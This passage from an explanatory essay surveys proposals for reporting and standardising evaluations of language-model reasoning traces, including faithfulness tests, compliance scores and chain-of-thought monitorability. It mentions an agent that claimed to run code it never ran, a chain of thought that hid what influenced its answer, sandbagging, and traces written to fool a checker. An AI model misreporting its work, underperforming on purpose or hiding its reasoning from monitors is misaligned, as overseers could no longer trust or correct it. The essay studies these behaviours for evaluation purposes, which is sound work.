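These levels would make weak claims easier to spot, but they rank papers only by validity. A paper can reach the top level without any evidence of faithfulness, as the proof audit by Wang and colleagues did. Lanham and colleagues' tests of faithfulness fit neither Level 1 nor Level 2. Level 2 also covers both proofs accepted by Lean and traces rated by a language model, although the ratings are much weaker evidence. Separate labels for validity and faithfulness would describe such papers better.

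### Accuracy at different token limits

If reasoning is a kind of search, as Nwadike and colleagues argue, a model should write more on hard problems than on easy ones. As a simple test, they limit how much the model can write, measure its accuracy at each limit and average the results:

anytime accuracy = (1 ÷ K) × Σₖ Acc(bₖ)

K is the number of limits, and Acc(bₖ) is the accuracy when the model can write at most bₖ tokens or steps. Suppose two models get these results:

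| Token limit | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 30% |
| 2,000 | 70% | 70% |
| 4,000 | 70% | 90% |
| Average | 60% | 50% |

Model A has the higher average because it reaches correct answers sooner, although model B solves more problems when it has 4,000 tokens. The choice of limits also affects the comparison. If researchers added limits of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens and neither model improved, both averages would be 63.3%. A paper should therefore report the whole curve.

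The anytime-accuracy curve doesn't show whether a model stops at the right time, because the researcher decides when to cut the model off. For tasks with an explicit stop action, Nwadike and colleagues also want papers to report how often the model stops too early or too late. Anytime accuracy uses only the answers, so it isn't evidence that a trace is valid or faithful. A model that benefits only from the extra computation could produce the same curve as one that uses its written steps.

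### Four requirements for benchmarks

To make checking traces routine, Nwadike and colleagues want every reasoning benchmark to:

1. include a program that generates new problems of the same kind, so that models can't succeed by memorising a fixed set
2. come with a checker, so that different research groups calculate the validity rates in the same way
3. specify a structured format for the steps, such as proof steps or tool logs
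4. require researchers to report the token limits, sampling settings and tools they used, and encourage them to publish accuracy at several limits

Under the proposed standard, researchers would describe a benchmark that can't support mechanical checks of reasoning steps as a test of task performance, not as strong evidence of reasoning. The requirements suit mathematics, logic and software better than law or medicine, where few steps can be checked mechanically.

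None of the four proposals requires a faithfulness test. The third could make traces less informative, because a model might solve the problem in hidden text and write the structured steps afterwards for the checker. Researchers would still need to test whether the answer came from those steps.

### A checklist without a score

Lawrence and Maasch, in *Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, argue that researchers should define reasoning before they measure it. They define it as the process of selecting rules and applying them to prior beliefs and current evidence to update those beliefs. They consider the process valid if the system applies its rules exactly. This differs from the validity of a trace, since a system could write correct steps without having followed them. They call a system a "reasoning zombie" if it behaves like a reasoner but has no valid reasoning process.

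Lawrence and Maasch's checklist has 23 items on definitions, validity, evaluation and trustworthiness. Researchers have to explain why their tests measure reasoning as they defined it, and measure the quality of both the process and the output. They also have to state whether anything guarantees that the trace reflects the model's internal process. If nothing does, they should explain how much faithfulness users can reasonably expect.

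The checklist has no metric or pass mark, so two papers could complete every item without having comparable results. It would be most useful for catching mismatches between what a paper claims and what it tests. Wang and colleagues, for example, would have had to explain why their "proof-faithfulness audit" tested only validity.

### Compliance, coherence and clinical reasoning

Other proposals do give scores. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) check whether an AI agent followed a recommended procedure. They write a list of yes/no questions for each task, and a language model answers them from the agent's full log. The compliance score is the percentage of yes answers. A weighted version deducts more when the agent skips important steps.

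In one task, an agent must work out how many points the Formula 1 drivers over 28 scored in the race after the one where Kimi Räikkönen said "leave me alone, I know what I'm doing!" The agent is scored on 12 questions, including whether it looked up the race calendar and whether it used a code interpreter to add up the points. An agent running on GPT-4.1 gave the correct answer, 46, but did the addition without the interpreter. It scored 92, or 84 when the questions were weighted. GPT-4.1-mini had a weighted score of 97 but got the drivers wrong and so gave the wrong answer. o3-mini scored 25, partly because it wrote as if it had run code that it never ran.

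Comparing an agent's account with its log is a limited test of faithfulness. It can expose invented tool calls, but the score can't show whether the agent used what a tool returned, and Gritta and colleagues warn that even the best judges can miss needless tool calls. Evaluators also need the full log, which outsiders often can't get. Their study covered only 20 tasks and three models. On the 15 tasks from an existing benchmark, o3-mini got six right with an average weighted compliance of 44.3, while GPT-4.1-mini got five right with 70.2, so neither accuracy nor compliance can substitute for the other.

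Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, propose six scores for language models in general, each from 0 to 1:

- **Correctness:** the share of answers that are right
- **Consistency:** how often repeated runs give the same answer
- **Robustness:** how often a right answer stays right when the question is reworded
- **Local coherence:** how rarely neighbouring sentences in the trace contradict each other
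- **Efficiency:** correctness balanced against the length of the output
- **Stability:** how similar in meaning the traces from repeated runs are

Coherence and stability are the only metrics that use the trace, and neither tests whether a step is correct. A trace containing "3 × 12 = 34" and then "34 − 5 = 29" could get full marks for coherence because the second line agrees with the first. A one-sentence response automatically gets full marks for coherence. Of the seven models tested, Phi-2 had the highest coherence (0.860) and the lowest correctness (0.426). Şenol and colleagues suggest causal faithfulness as a possible extension but don't measure it.

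One study's program for scoring answers had to be corrected because it counted the "d" in "drastic" as the multiple-choice answer D and the "5" in "25" as the answer 5. Even a report that gives only accuracy should therefore explain how its scoring program extracts answers.

*Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Agha, Jalil and colleagues, 2026) adapts one of the structured ratings used to assess the reasoning of doctors and medical students into a tool called REACT-AI. It covers 13 skills in four areas: data gathering, interpretation, management, and reflection. Raters compare each response with written descriptions and give each skill 1 to 3 points. They average the points within each area and add the four averages, so the total runs from 4 to 12. To convert the total to a percentage, they subtract 4 and divide by 8, so a total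 of 8 becomes 50%.

Agha and colleagues state that REACT-AI assesses the quality of the written reasoning, not its faithfulness. A model could earn points for recognising uncertainty by writing about it, even if the uncertainty had no influence on its recommendation. Their paper is a study plan, and they expect results in winter 2027.

The plan's rules for judges would be useful in any standard. No model judges a model from its own family. Two judges score each response, and a third joins if they differ by more than one point on any skill. Before the judges work without human raters, they must reach set levels of agreement with clinicians, including a weighted kappa of at least 0.60. Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. If the judges fall short on a skill, people score that skill instead.

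### What the OECD and AI companies publish

The OECD's catalogue lists faithfulness as a metric but does not require anyone to report it. The OECD says that neither it nor its member countries vet or endorse the listed metrics. The catalogue's faithfulness formula checks an answer against a supplied text, so a company could report a high "faithfulness" score without testing a reasoning trace.

OpenAI regularly reports a related measure, monitorability, in its system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and risks. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) say OpenAI will include it for future frontier reasoning models as long as monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy. OpenAI also added results to the cards of four earlier models and released most of the tests so that other developers can use them. The GPT-5.5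 card included monitorability results, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5: The System Card*, described as mostly similar to those of past models.

Guan and colleagues say OpenAI doesn't aim for faithfulness itself because it is too strict a requirement for monitoring and "operationally hard or impossible to measure". In their example, a model doing long multiplication may not write down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its trace is then not fully faithful, but a monitor that knows the fact can still follow it.

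The first reason is convincing for a monitor that looks for particular kinds of misbehaviour, but less so for an auditor who needs to know whether something the trace omits changed the answer. The second reason applies to faithfulness as a whole, but OpenAI already measures part of it with intervention tests that come close to checking whether a trace discloses a hint.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives separate monitorability scores for chains of different lengths and for monitors with different access, which shows differences that one overall score would hide. When the monitor saw only the chain of thought, Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths, mainly because Astra's chains were shorter and less informative. When the monitor saw only actions and final outputs, Astra scored higher, though this was not always an improvement. In one test, both models leaked confidential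 figures, and Astra's monitor did better because Astra hid them less skilfully. In a test with health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain gave reasons that looked independent of that opinion.

OpenAI also leaves out the results of an intervention test as unreliable if fewer than 10% of the items show a detectable effect. In one training run, monitorability had seemed to fall on a test of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The new rule excluded the later results because the model had mostly stopped sandbagging and the apparent fall came from random variation.

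Mayne and colleagues report that Anthropic dropped its hint test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test's earlier results therefore can't show how faithfulness changed from one model to the next.

### A sample report

The following report combines the most useful parts of these proposals. Larch-1 is an invented model, and all of the numbers are invented.

| Item | Result for Larch-1 (invented) |
|---|---|
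| Conditions | 500 newly generated word problems; one attempt each; 4,000-token limit; no tools |
| Accuracy | 430 of 500 correct (86%; 95% confidence interval 82.7% to 88.8%) |
| Accuracy by token limit | 41% at 500; 63% at 1,000; 80% at 2,000; 86% at 4,000 |
| Step validity, from a program that checks arithmetic | 96% of steps valid on average; every step valid in 355 of 500 traces (71%) |
| Altered steps: 400 edits, two on each of 200 problems | Expected new answer: 248 (62%). Mistake pointed out and corrected: 72 (18%). Answer unchanged without comment: 60 (15%). Some other answer: 20 (5%) |
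| Hint to a wrong answer, on the 430 problems solved without it | 100 answers switched to the hinted one; 4 did so in a repeat without the hint |
| Hint acknowledged, out of 100 | Text search: 74. Lenient judge: 83. Strict judge: 51 |
| Check on the strict judge | Agreed with human readers on 92 of 100 traces |
| Access to raw traces | The developer tested raw traces; outside users see only summaries |

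The accuracy figure shows that Larch-1 doesn't usually fail on problems of this kind. Because the problems are new, it can't have memorised their answers, though it may have been trained on very similar ones. The results by token limit show that it can't solve most of the problems within 500 tokens.

The step-validity line shows that some correct answers came with incorrect arithmetic. Only 355 traces passed every check, so at least 75 of the 430 correct answers had a mistake in the trace. The checker tests only arithmetic, so a trace that passed could still be based on a misreading of the problem.

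The 248 expected changes show that the written steps sometimes affect the answer. The 60 unchanged answers are harder to interpret, because they don't prove that the model ignored the edited step.

The repeat without the hint shows that chance doesn't explain most of the 100 switched answers. The next line shows that Larch-1 doesn't always disclose the hint, because even the lenient judge found 17 traces that didn't. But the counts of traces that disclosed it range from 51 to 83, so the report can't support a single disclosure rate. The check on the strict judge shows that it didn't often disagree with human readers, although those readers, like the judge, saw only the text.

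The last line rules out a summariser as the cause of the omissions. Readers also learn from it that outsiders can't repeat the tests on the raw traces.

The report has no overall score. Averaging the 71% for valid traces, the 62% for altered steps and the 51% for disclosed hints would give about 61%, but this number wouldn't measure any particular property of the model.

### One standard or several measures

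A single required score would make models easy to compare and prevent developers from choosing whichever measure made their model look best. But no existing score is reliable enough for this, because different tests often give conflicting results for the same model. A required score could also become a training target.

People also use traces for different purposes, and a good result for one purpose is weak evidence for another. For example, a valid proof is enough for a mathematician, but an auditor checking for bias needs to find influences that the trace omits.

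For now, it makes more sense to standardise what reports disclose and let their purpose determine the tests. Every report could state the conditions, the number of cases, the error rates of its checkers and who had access to the raw traces. Lawrence and Maasch similarly want each paper to state its own definition of reasoning, without asking researchers to agree on one.

The main risk is that developers will run many tests and publish only the favorable results. Agha and colleagues guard against this by registering their hypotheses and fixing the model versions and judging rules before generating any AI responses. Developers could likewise name their tests in advance and repeat them on each new model. Reporting a single faithfulness score would become reasonable if one metric worked for both right and wrong answers whose causes were known, and still worked after developers had trained models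 to score well on it.
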